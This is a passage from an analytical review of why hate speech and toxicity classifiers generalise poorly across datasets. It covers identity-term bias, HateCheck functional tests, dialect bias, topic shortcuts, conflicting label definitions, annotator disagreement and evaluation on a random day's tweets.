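Its influence comes from the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, and had noticed that early versions of their classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. They counted identity terms, words that name a demographic group, in their Wikipedia training comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in their test sample were toxic,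 and if the same share holds for the training data, then

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing "gay" was thus about six times as likely to be toxic as an average one. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives almost the same figure from a direct count, in which 57.4% of the 868 comments with the word were toxic. The same calculation gives only 11% for "black" and 12% for "white", barely above the average. Training on these comments would have done little to make a classifier associate "black" and "white", the colours of chess pieces, with toxicity, though Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh used other training data.

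Wikipedia editors who used the word "gay" on talk pages were more likely to be insulting someone than discussing gay people. A keyword search didn't produce this pattern, since the comments were mostly a random sample, with extra ones from users whom the site had blocked. Random sampling removes the shortcuts that a keyword search creates, but not those that come from how people on the site write.

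Dixon and colleagues then weakened the association to see how the errors would change. They added to the training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, that contained the over-represented terms. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of comments containing it down to the average for comments of similar length. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 passages chosen at random. They tested the models on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything".

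If identity terms had no effect, a classifier's false-positive rate would be the same for every term. Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps between each term's rate and the overall rate. The total fell by 29% in the model trained with the targeted passages and rose by 5% in the control, which was trained with the same amount of other text. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The difference between the two models is strong evidence that the word association caused many of the false positives.

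However, most of the variation remained. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares an early version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later one trained using this technique, and finds the bias shrank but did not disappear. BERT's greater ability to use context did not solve the problem either. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier work in which a BERT classifier gave too much attention to identity terms and too little to the words around them.

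### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of comparison into a suite of 29 functional tests, each a set of short texts that checks one ability, such as recognising that "not" has reversed the meaning of a sentence. The team chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hate speech. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble it, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word.

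Most sentences come from templates that the team filled with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed the sentence and others from the same template. That left 3,728 sentences.

The team tested two BERT models, one trained on AHSD and the other on the tweet dataset from Founta and colleagues. They also tested Perspective's "identity attack" score and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system labelled correctly in eight of the tests.

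| Test | Correct label | BERT (AHSD) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements naming a group | harmless | 21 | 59 | 84 | 100 |
| Positive statements naming a group | harmless | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | harmless | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Criticism that quotes hate speech | harmless | 27 | 33 | 16 | 80 |
| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 40 | 33 | 28 | 19 |
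| Hate using a slur | hateful | 60 | 41 | 66 | 50 |
| Harmless swearing | harmless | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Hate with swearing | hateful | 83 | 73 | 100 | 1 |

SiftNinja scored well on harmless sentences because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it found only 9% of the hate. The other three systems wrongly flagged 87% to 96% of the sentences that deny or reject a hateful idea. Perspective, the most accurate overall, also flagged more than 80% of the sentences in which someone criticises hate speech. All three seem to have reacted to a hateful phrase without accounting for the words that reversed its meaning.

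Some results suggest that classifiers react to particular words. The AHSD model correctly labelled 35% of the template sentences about women, but between 69% and 74% of those about each of the other groups, although the sentences differed only in the name of the group. The contrast was even sharper for reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. The model accepted all 15 sentences with a reclaimed use of "bitch" but none of the 32 with reclaimed uses of two slurs for gay men. If it could recognise reclaimed use in general, its results would not differ so much from word to word.

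The BERT models and Perspective did well on both hateful and harmless swearing, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models can distinguish between different uses of some swear words. These results seem to count against the view that classifiers learn only words and topics. But the hateful sentences in these tests name a group, while harmless ones such as "Fucking hell, what a day" do not. The AHSD model flagged 79% of neutral statements that name a group, so a rule of flagging any mention of a group would explain most of its success on these tests.

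Perspective does not treat every swear word as hate, since it labelled 84% of the neutral statements containing swearing as not hateful. This result is still compatible with a fairly simple reliance on words. Perspective could have been adding up word weights, if a swear word and the name of a group were enough to cross the threshold together but not alone. Adding up weights would also explain why it failed on nearly every negated sentence.

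Röttger and colleagues caution that a good score on one of their tests shows only that a model lacks that particular weakness. A bad score may come from gaps in the training data or from a limit of the model itself, though the two BERT models had different weaknesses and differed only in their training data. The test sentences are invented and average about nine words, so the percentages are not error rates for real posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages, with 25 to 27 tests in each.

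### Dialect

Classifiers can also learn to use features of a dialect as shortcuts. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple word-based classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including AHSD. They then tested the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was typical of African Americans and 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white Americans. To separate the two groups, they used a statistical model that other researchers had built by matching the locations of tweets with census data.

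The classifier trained on AHSD labelled 17% of the tweets in African-American English as offensive and 4.9% as hate speech, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of the other tweets. Across the five classifiers, the rate was higher for African-American English in nine of eleven such comparisons.

The tweets in AHSD came from a keyword search for thousands of terms from Hatebase, but some terms that are common in African-American English occurred far more often on Twitter than the rest. The dataset therefore contains many tweets in the dialect, and annotators labelled many of them offensive because of the same few words. A classifier could then learn to associate other, harmless features of the dialect with the label.

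To test this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword. Most of the differences shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets with a variant of the n-word, the AHSD classifier labelled 58% of those in African-American English as hate speech, compared with 65% of the others. Other gaps remained, and one grew. Among tweets containing "bitch", the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of those in African-American English as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of the others. The keyword alone cannot explain this gap, because every tweet in the comparison contained it.

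The study's evidence for a disparity is stronger than its evidence for the cause. Nobody had labelled the tweets for abuse, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in abuse between the two groups of tweets. Davidson and colleagues did not examine which features of the dialect affected the classifiers. Altering those features while keeping the meaning, as Garg's team did with identity terms, would be a better test of the cause.

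### Training without the Wikipedia topics

If topics peculiar to a dataset cause errors elsewhere, removing them from the training data should reduce those errors. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tried this in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), using about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They sorted the comments into 20 topics with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Eleven of the topics were about running Wikipedia, such as citing sources, deleting articles and formatting pages. They covered 54% of the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

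They trained BERT on all the comments, then without the harmless comments on Wikipedia topics, and then without any comments on those topics. They tested each version on tweets from Founta's dataset and from Waseem and Hovy's. The table gives the percentage of tweets that each version labelled correctly.

| Test tweets | All comments | No harmless comments on Wikipedia topics | No comments on Wikipedia topics |
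|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62 | 67 | 65 |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26 | 30 | 28 |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35 | 40 | 32 |
| Harmless (Founta) | 96 | 97 | 97 |

Removing harmless comments from the training data raises the share of toxic ones, which usually makes a classifier catch more offensive texts but also wrongly flag more harmless ones. This happened when Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko removed harmless comments at random. When they removed harmless comments on Wikipedia topics instead, accuracy improved on both offensive and harmless tweets, so the change in class balance can't fully explain the improvement.

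In another of their experiments, a model trained only on Wikipedia topics labelled many harmless tweets as toxic. This was apparently because it had learned to recognise harmless comments by their discussion of articles and editing, which is rare on Twitter.

However, macro-F1 on the tweets rose only from 0.89 to 0.91 at best, and the model still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. More than half the dataset had contributed nothing to performance on either Wikipedia or Twitter, which is useful to know before paying annotators. But Wikipedia topics account for only a small part of the model's errors.

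Performance depended much more on how openly abusive the tweets were. The model trained on all the comments recognised at least 99% of the offensive tweets in the topic made up mostly of swear words and insults. It correctly labelled just 26% of the harmless tweets in that topic, though there were only about 50 of them. The model found abuse without such words much harder to detect. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly abusive language*, argue that existing datasets make this kind of abuse difficult to learn.

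### Hate against groups missing from the training data

A classifier that has learned what hate speech is should recognise it whichever group it attacks. In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) tested this by training the same language model, T5, on several datasets. They then counted how many of 6,196 tweets that express hatred indirectly, for example through stereotypes or irony, each version caught.

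After training on four datasets about hatred of women, the classifier caught 1.1% of the 801 tweets against Muslims and 2.8% of the 1,391 tweets against Black people. After training on two datasets about race and immigration, it caught 63% of the tweets against Muslims and 35% of those against Black people. Even similar datasets gave very different results. A model trained on the HatEval tweets about immigrants caught 52% of the tweets against Black people, while one trained on Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets, which are mostly anti-Muslim, caught 2.4%.

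These results fit the view that classifiers learn the vocabulary of particular prejudices. However, all the test tweets were hateful, so the figures measure only recall, and a program that flagged everything would score 100%. The model trained on HatEval's immigration tweets had a macro-F1 of only 0.39 on its own test set, and it may have caught so many hateful tweets partly because it flagged too much. The model trained on hatred of women caught only a third of the tweets about gender, of which there were just 58, so it was poor at detecting indirect hate of any kind. Some of its training datasets also counted only misogyny as hateful, which would have taught it to ignore racism.

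A study from 2022 gives the best evidence against a strong form of this view, in which classifiers learn little except topics. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz, in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, collected 100,000 tweets in English and another 100,000 in Turkish, divided equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sport. They used the same method of collection and the same labelling rules throughout, so a classifier that moved from one topic to another met new subject matter under the same definition of hate. They trained BERT models on one topic, tested them on another, and calculated

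recovery = score of a model trained on another topic / score of a model trained on the test topic

Average recovery was 96% in English and 92% in Turkish. Tweets about gender were the hardest for models trained on other topics, but recovery on them was 91% in both languages.

Those percentages are inflated because Toraman and colleagues used a weighted F1, which gives common classes more weight. About 66% of the English tweets were neither hateful nor offensive, so a program that labelled every tweet normal would score about 0.52, or 63% of what the models scored on the topics they were trained on. On a new topic, the models kept about 89% of their advantage over this baseline. The same calculation gives 88% in Turkish, where hateful tweets are much more common. The loss on hateful tweets could still be larger than these averages suggest.

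The way Toraman and colleagues collected their tweets may explain why the loss was so small. They searched for neutral words such as "mosque", "football" and "president" and kept everything they found, most of which was harmless. A classifier could not learn to treat "football" as a sign of hate, because the word appeared in thousands of ordinary tweets about matches. In Waseem and Hovy's data the word did predict the label, and the classifier used it. Classifiers seem to rely on topics when the collection method makes topics predict the label, and to learn something more general when it does not. Since changing only the topic caused so little loss here, much of the loss between independently built datasets probably has other causes. One may be that their annotators applied different definitions of offence.

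## The view that there is no single thing to detect

A second explanation for the losses is that datasets are labeled by different standards. Nearly the same post can be labeled offensive in one dataset and inoffensive in another, so a classifier that has perfectly learned the first dataset's standard will make errors on the second. Research teams may have given their annotators different definitions, in which case they could solve the problem by agreeing on one. Or people may judge the same post differently even when they are given the same definition. In that case, no label is correct for everyone, and a classifier can at best match the judgments of one group of readers.

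### Similar labels, different rules

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares the definitions of six English datasets: AHSD, HatEval, TCC, Waseem and Hovy's tweets, an earlier edition of TRAC, and 4,000 tweets labelled for misogyny.

Waseem and Hovy listed eleven signs of hate speech. The first is the use of a sexist or racial slur, and another is support for hashtags such as #BanIslam. For AHSD, Davidson and colleagues required that a tweet express hatred towards a group or be meant to humiliate or insult its members. They excluded slurs that people use in other ways. A tweet quoting a rap lyric that contains a slur would count as hate speech under Waseem and Hovy's list, but at most as offensive in AHSD.

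HatEval's guidelines are also long and specific, and their examples of hate speech include references to immigrants as "competitors in the distribution of government resources". A polite complaint that immigrants get public housing first would therefore be hateful in HatEval, but OLID's annotators, who were looking for profanity, insults and threats, might well have labelled it inoffensive. A profane insult to a referee would be offensive in OLID but not hateful in HatEval. In these two datasets, neither label is a subset of the other, so changing a classifier's threshold would not turn one into the other. Researchers who merge datasets nevertheless usually treat hate speech as one kind of offensive language, as Dmonte and colleagues did in GenOffense.

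Other definitions are too vague to compare. The TRAC guidelines define covert aggression as any text in which aggression "is not overtly expressed", which taken literally includes text with no aggression in it. Fortuna and colleagues could find no definitions for TCC. Its makers meant "obscene" and "insult" to be subtypes of "toxic", but 317 comments are labelled "obscene" and not "toxic", and 301 are labelled "insult" and not "toxic". These are a small share of the dataset's roughly 16,000 harmful comments, but they suggest that the annotators had no clear rule to follow.

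A mismatch of this kind can produce a very low score even when a model has learned its training task well. The lowest score in GenOffense is the 0.20 that BERT got on AHSD after training on OHS, whose annotators marked only hate speech. In AHSD's test set 82% of the tweets count as offensive, but only about 5% of the collection is hate speech. A perfect hate speech detector would flag only that 5%, so its recall on "offensive" tweets would be about 6% and its macro-F1 about 0.22, close to the OHS model's score.

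The OHS model may still be a poor hate speech detector. A program that flagged nothing would score 0.15 on the same test, so a poor model that rarely flags anything could also score 0.20. To find out, someone would have to look at which tweets the model flagged. But the score is no evidence that the model failed to learn what its annotators meant by hate.

Differences in definition cannot account for all the losses, however. HASOC and OLID define offensive language similarly, since both cover profanity and insults as well as hate. Yet BERT trained on OLID scored 0.64 on HASOC, compared with 0.76 for the model trained on HASOC. The gap was much larger on OLID, where the model trained on HASOC scored 0.49 and the one trained on OLID scored 0.81. Scores for single pairs in that benchmark are noisy, but if definitions were the main problem, models should transfer better than this between two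 datasets with nearly the same definition.

### Which labels resemble one another

Fortuna and colleagues also tried to measure how close the labels are. They used fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers and gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. They averaged the lists for the words in each post, then averaged the results for the posts under each label. Finally, they measured the distances between the label averages.

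AHSD's hate speech lay close to HatEval's hate speech and TCC's "identity hate", but farther from Waseem and Hovy's hate speech, racism and sexism. Yin and Zubiaga note that this fits the transfer results, because classifiers trained on either AHSD or Waseem and Hovy's tweets do badly on the other. Fortuna and colleagues could not explain why Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were closer to TCC's toxic comments than to the tweets labelled misogynous. TCC's "toxic" and TRAC's "aggressive" also lay far apart, although both are umbrella terms for bad behaviour online.

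These distances are weaker evidence about definitions than they seem. An average of word lists reflects what the posts are about and how their authors write. If one team applied a single definition to tweets about football commentators and to arguments between Wikipedia editors, the two sets of abusive posts would still lie far apart. The distances may therefore measure the differences in words and topics that are the cause of failure in the first explanation.

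The same doubt applies to their measure of homogeneity, the average distance between posts that share a label. Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets were the most alike, and AHSD's hate speech was the least alike. Fortuna and colleagues take the similarity of the racist tweets as a sign that specific categories such as racism are well defined. But most of those tweets were about Muslims, and two users wrote most of the collection's hateful tweets, so the racist tweets would resemble one another however racism was defined.

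In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues tested how well Perspective's toxicity score distinguished posts with each label from harmless ones in the datasets. It did best on "toxic" and "offensive" posts and worst on aggression, racism, severe toxicity and threats. Its F1 for hate speech was higher on AHSD than on HatEval, and lower still on TCC. They conclude that each dataset has "its own flavor of hate speech".

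The TCC result is hard to explain that way. Perspective uses the same categories as TCC and its training data included text from Wikipedia, so it should have matched TCC well. Class balance is a likelier cause. Roughly a quarter of AHSD is hate speech once the merely offensive tweets are removed. In TCC, only a tenth of the comments are harmful in any way, and identity hate is one of the smaller labels. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 0.87 if 23% of the posts were hateful and 0.26 if 1% were. Fortuna and colleagues observe that Perspective did better on TCC's larger categories.

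In 2021, the same three researchers ran a much larger experiment, in which they gave nine public datasets a common set of labels and trained about 1,700 classifiers of four types, including BERT. Classifiers trained on broad labels such as "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" transferred better than those trained on "hate speech". Similarly, in GenOffense, the models trained on the two datasets with only hate speech labels transferred worst. The team then used another model to predict how well each classifier would do on a new dataset. They found that a classifier had to perform well on its own dataset to transfer well. Transfer also depended on the choice of training and target labels and on the share of words in the new dataset that were missing from the old one. Labels and vocabulary vary together across only nine datasets, so the researchers could not determine how much each contributed,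 but the results give some support to both explanations.

### Nine classifiers and three million comments

If training data carries a standard of offence, classifiers trained on different datasets should disagree about the same comments. KhudaBukhsh, who had worked on the chess experiment, tested this with a larger team in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues, 2023). They ran a noise audit, which measures how much several judges' decisions vary on the same cases. The judges are usually people, such as insurance underwriters, but in this study they were nine classifiers.

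The team sampled three million of 92 million YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, the three main American cable news channels. Nine classifiers each labelled every comment as offensive or not. Eight of them were the same BERT model trained on different well-known datasets, so differences among those eight come from the training data, apart from a little randomness in training.

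The nine classifiers agreed little more than they would have by chance. Fleiss's kappa was 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 for comments on the three channels. Of the three million comments, nearly half were flagged by no classifier, 17.5% (about 525,000) by exactly one, and only 0.03% (around 900) by all nine. The remaining third or so, roughly a million comments, were flagged by at least two classifiers but not by all nine.

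For about half the comments in the sample, whether a platform removed them depended on which of nine datasets it had used to train its classifier, and it would have had no obvious reason to prefer one dataset over the others.

Nobody labelled the three million comments, so the audit can't show which classifiers were wrong, but it does give a minimum for their average error rate. Under any single standard of offence, at least one of the nine classifiers is wrong whenever they disagree. They disagreed on just over half the comments, so their average error rate must be at least one ninth of that, or about 6%. The true rate could be far higher, and one or two classifiers could be responsible for most of the errors.

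### Disagreement from thresholds alone

The low kappas do not necessarily mean that the classifiers had different ideas of offence. Kappa also depends on how often each one flags. Suppose that two classifiers rank all comments in exactly the same order, from most to least offensive, but one flags the top 5% and the other the top 30%. They disagree only about the 25% in between, so they agree on 75% of comments. The agreement expected by chance is

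*p*ₑ = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.68

and kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. That is as low as the lowest figure in the audit, from two classifiers with identical views about which comments are worse.

With nine classifiers the problem is more general. For each comment, Fleiss's kappa uses only the number of classifiers that flagged it, *k*. The share of pairs that agree about that comment is

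agreement = [*k*(*k* − 1) + (9 − *k*)(8 − *k*)] / 72

so a comment with one flag has an agreement of 0.78, and a comment with four flags has 0.44. It makes no difference which classifiers did the flagging. Any set of counts, including the ones that Weerasooriya and colleagues found, could therefore come from nine classifiers that ranked every comment identically and differed only in where they drew the line. The loosest of them would flag about half of all comments and the strictest 0.03%.

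That extreme case is implausible because a classifier that strict would be useless, but a milder form of it is very likely. The training sets in the audit ranged from 9% to 83% offensive, much like those in GenOffense, and a model trained mostly on offensive posts tends to flag more, so some of the disagreement must come from that. Someone could find out how much by setting all nine thresholds so that each classifier flagged, say, the top 10% of comments, and then recalculating kappa. If kappa rose to 0.7, the disagreement would mostly be due to strictness, which is easy to correct. If it stayed near 0.25, the classifiers would be detecting different things.

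Even if the classifiers flagged comments at equal rates, a low kappa could mean either that they had learned different definitions of offensive language or that they had learned different shortcuts, with one reacting to swear words and another to the names of groups. Comments on American politics were also unfamiliar text for most of the classifiers, and models tend to disagree more on text unlike their training data.

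### What Republicans, Democrats and independents find offensive

*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* also examines disagreement among people. Raters who identified as Republicans, Democrats or independents judged 2,310 of the YouTube comments. For each comment, they said whether they found it offensive and whether people with other political beliefs would. "Vicarious offence" is the paper's term for the second judgment.

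Judgments differed considerably by political party. The highest agreement between any two of the three groups was a kappa of 0.43, well above the figures for the machines but low for judgments used as the correct answers in training. Agreement was lower on divisive subjects. The groups agreed barely more than they would by chance on comments about guns, and the same was true of most pairs of groups on abortion.

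Raters were also bad at predicting one another's reactions. Republicans were the worst at guessing what other groups would find offensive, and their own reactions were the hardest for others to guess. The 2023 version of ChatGPT could not reliably predict the groups' reactions either. Republicans may have been harder to predict partly because they disagree among themselves more than Democrats do. That would make a Republican rater harder to predict than a Democratic one, even for someone who understood both groups well.

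The result matters for how researchers collect labels, because an annotator who wants to be fair might ignore personal taste and mark what most readers would find offensive. These raters were poor at such vicarious judgements.

The team chose comments for the human study by how much the classifiers disagreed about them, so many were probably borderline, and the figure of 0.43 may not reflect agreement on YouTube comments in general. A random sample would have contained many more comments that no classifier flagged, and people would probably have agreed about most of those. Kappa can also be close to zero when two groups agree on most comments, so the near-zero kappas on guns and abortion do not necessarily mean widespread disagreement. The difference between parties is real, but its size on ordinary comments is unknown.

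### How disagreement limits a classifier

When readers differ, the label in a dataset depends on who happened to be on the panel. Suppose that 40% of possible annotators would call a certain tweet hateful. Three of them drawn at random will return a majority for "hateful" with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

A classifier does best on such tweets by calling them all harmless, and it will still be wrong about 35% of the time. No amount of training data would help, because the label depends partly on chance.

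This limit applies equally to a classifier's own test set and to other datasets. Random disagreement lowers every score, and it may be one reason BERT averages only 0.80 on familiar data in GenOffense. It does not explain why the average falls another 21 points on other datasets. Disagreement could explain that drop only if the annotators of one dataset differed consistently from those of another, as the party groups did.

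Annotators of different datasets may well judge offensiveness differently. Yin and Zubiaga list some datasets labelled by experts, such as Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and others labelled by crowd workers, such as AHSD. Research on annotators has also found consistent differences between groups. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic, and in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. Annotators agree much more about extreme content. Those in eight countries differed widely on the harm of sexually explicit language, but in all eight they regarded support for mass murder as very harmful.

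Teixeira Fortuna, who led the comparison of six datasets, argues in the doctoral thesis *Re-thinking large scale hate speech identification* (2023) that hate speech is too subjective and dependent on context for the field's conventions, which include treating agreement between annotators as a measure of a dataset's quality and judging classifiers by precision and recall on a benchmark. On this view, classifiers fail on new datasets partly because the tests score them against a fixed right answer that does not exist.

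### One written definition, or every annotator's view

Röttger and colleagues accept that there is no objective truth about what is hateful, but they think dataset makers can choose how to handle this, and they describe two approaches. In descriptive annotation, the makers ask annotators for their own opinions and keep every answer, much as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, the makers write one detailed standard and ask annotators to apply it whether or not they agree with it.

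The choice between descriptive and prescriptive labels depends on their purpose. A researcher who wants to know how views of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends prescriptive labels for content moderation. Röttger and colleagues complain that most existing datasets follow neither approach. The datasets' creators gave annotators a little guidance, let them fill the gaps with their own opinions, and then took a majority vote. The resulting labels neither record the range of opinion nor consistently follow any one standard.

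Each approach has drawbacks. Descriptive labels need dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post to represent a population's views. One team recruited 641 but had them label just 15 posts. Such labels also make mistakes hard to find, because an annotator who misread a post looks the same as one with an unusual opinion. Under a prescriptive approach, any disagreement means that an annotator made an error or the guidelines have a gap, and the dataset's makers can then fix it. But the guidelines are hard to write. Facebook's ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Someone also has to choose whose standard to write down, and may leave out the people whom the hate speech targets.

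To find out how much instructions matter, the team recruited 60 annotators and randomly split them into three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 tweets from AHSD as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition of hate speech only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

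Detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78. The objection about flag rates does not apply here. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from the table, was between 0.67 and 0.71 in all three groups, so the groups must have used the two labels in similar proportions. They differed in how consistently they applied the labels.

Giving annotators a short definition worked no better than asking for their personal opinion. Annotators with the definition also tended to disagree about the same tweets as those without it, which suggests that they read it and then went by their own feelings. Many teams have given crowd workers little more than a short definition. The low agreement in earlier datasets, such as the 0.46 for HateXplain, may therefore reflect the instructions as much as differences in people's views.

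The best reply to the claim that offence is too subjective to detect is that people with different opinions can apply the same rules. The experiment supporting this was small, with 200 tweets from one keyword search, but the annotators of HateDay, a random sample of tweets from a single day, also reached high agreement with a clear written definition.

The reply is stronger against the claim about people than against the claim about datasets. High agreement means that annotators applied a rule consistently, but two teams with different rules could each reach a kappa of 0.78 and still label the same tweet differently. Detailed guidelines would make such conflicts more regular, because annotators' own opinions would no longer affect the labels. A platform with its own written policy does have a single thing to detect, but it may not be what the annotators of any public dataset were asked to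 find.

The conflicts would be easier to repair if annotators recorded the reason for each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually apply a list of guidelines without noting which one they relied on, and it proposes storing the relevant guidelines with every label. A team that wanted to use HatEval under a narrower definition could then drop the tweets that annotators had marked as hateful only for describing immigrants as competitors for public money. Without that record, the team would have to read the tweets again.

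If differences in definition cause much of the loss between datasets, classifiers should transfer well wherever the definition stays the same. The small losses between topics in Toraman and colleagues' tweet dataset fit this prediction, but the tweets also shared a platform and a method of collection, so the common labelling rules may not fully explain the result.

### Errors under any definition

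Some of the failures in earlier tests are errors by any definition, including the one used to label the classifier's own training data. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets learned to flag ordinary talk of football, which none of their eleven criteria covers. The BERT model trained on AHSD flagged most of HateCheck's neutral statements naming a group, which the definition used for AHSD does not cover either.

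Disagreement between readers does not excuse these errors, because HateCheck excludes sentences that its annotators disputed. A classifier that flags "No Muslim deserves to die" is making a mistake, not applying a different standard of offence. The view that there is no single thing to detect applies best to posts that readers do dispute, such as a slur in a song lyric, a polite complaint about immigrants, or an angry comment about abortion.

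## The view that test sets do not resemble real traffic

The first two explanations give reasons for the fall in test scores, and both assume that the scores are accurate. Some researchers doubt the scores, including those from cross-dataset tests, because test sets collected by keyword search contain a far higher share of offensive posts than a platform does, and those posts are aimed at a different mix of targets.

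### What a keyword search changes

A surplus of offensive posts raises precision, but collecting posts by keyword search also changes which harmless posts are in the test. Most harmless tweets are about things like lunch or the weather, and few classifiers have trouble with them. The harmless tweets in AHSD all contain a term from a list of hateful words, so they are much easier to mistake for hate, and a classifier looks worse than it would on ordinary tweets. The sizes of these two opposing effects differ from dataset to dataset.

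Datasets also differ from real traffic in whose posts they contain. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages, 44 of which came entirely from Twitter. Most of the English-speaking users they could locate were in the United States or Britain, while India, Nigeria and Pakistan had far fewer than their numbers of English speakers would suggest. This matters because hate speech differs between countries. "Paki" is a slur in Britain but a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan, and the Fulani, an ethnic group, are a frequent target in Nigeria but not in Britain. None of the 29 English datasets reported the origin of both its posts and its annotators. Nearly half the crowd workers who labelled Founta and colleagues' English tweets were from Venezuela.

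For English, however, the mix of countries in the datasets is close to the mix on Twitter as a whole, with a correlation of 0.99. An American bias could make a classifier less accurate on Nigerian tweets, but it does not explain well why classifiers fail on English tweets in general. The evidence is also limited, since the team could determine the author's location for only 8% of the posts in the English datasets.

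### A random sample of one day's tweets

The best evidence for this view comes from *HateDay* (2025), in which Tonneau, Liu and colleagues tested classifiers on tweets chosen at random from all those posted on 21 September 2022. They drew twelve samples of 20,000 tweets. Eight samples each covered one language (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish or Turkish), and four each covered one country where Twitter users mostly write in English (the United States, India, Nigeria or Kenya). Three annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority decided. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, or about 140 per sample.

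Public classifiers had an average precision of 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, the suite of invented test sentences. Results were worst for languages from outside Europe. The team concluded that results on academic datasets greatly overstate how well classifiers work in practice, and that public models make too many mistakes to remove posts without human review.

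Some samples contain very few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample has 31, so each accounts for about a thirty-first of the average precision. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the score by at least 3 points. The average across the twelve samples is much more reliable than the score for any one of them.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used an enlarged version, with 540,000 tweets and more careful labels, to audit Twitter in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They found that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, less than half the earlier figure. The main reason is probably a change in definition. According to the description of the *HateDay* data, the original category of hate includes attacks on people for their politics, which Twitter's own rules did not count as hateful conduct. The team also checked every hateful label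 by hand, which may have removed some mistakes.

Labelling such a sample is hard, because an annotator might see only seven hateful tweets in 2,500. To keep annotators alert, the team hid four known examples of hate, scams or adult content in every batch of 2,500 and returned the batch for relabelling if an annotator missed any. Agreement on the three labels (hateful, offensive and neutral) was still only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.50, which is a reason for caution about the high agreement reported for the first version.

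Annotators disagreed more about the hateful tweets. In one analysis of 423 tweets whose final label was hateful, all three annotators had chosen that label for only 103. For 169, only one annotator had chosen it, and the final label came from a later discussion or review. If a classifier does not label one of these 169 tweets hateful, it is marked wrong, even though two of the three annotators did not choose that label either. Some of the low scores on random tweets therefore fit the second explanation, that readers do not share a single standard.

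### What the classifiers got wrong

Most of the false alarms in the 2026 audit were tweets that were offensive but not hateful, such as a profane insult that didn't target anyone's race or religion. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores and found that 38% were merely offensive. Only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so even a perfect ranking would have filled just 58% of that group with hateful tweets. However, a perfect ranking would have placed every hateful tweet above the rest, and the classifiers failed to do this.

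These errors are more serious for a site that bans only hate speech, which would be removing posts that its rules allow. On a site that bans all abuse, many of the offensive tweets would break the rules, so the classifiers' precision would be higher. The problem is worse on real traffic, where offensive tweets greatly outnumber hateful ones, than on a typical hate speech dataset.

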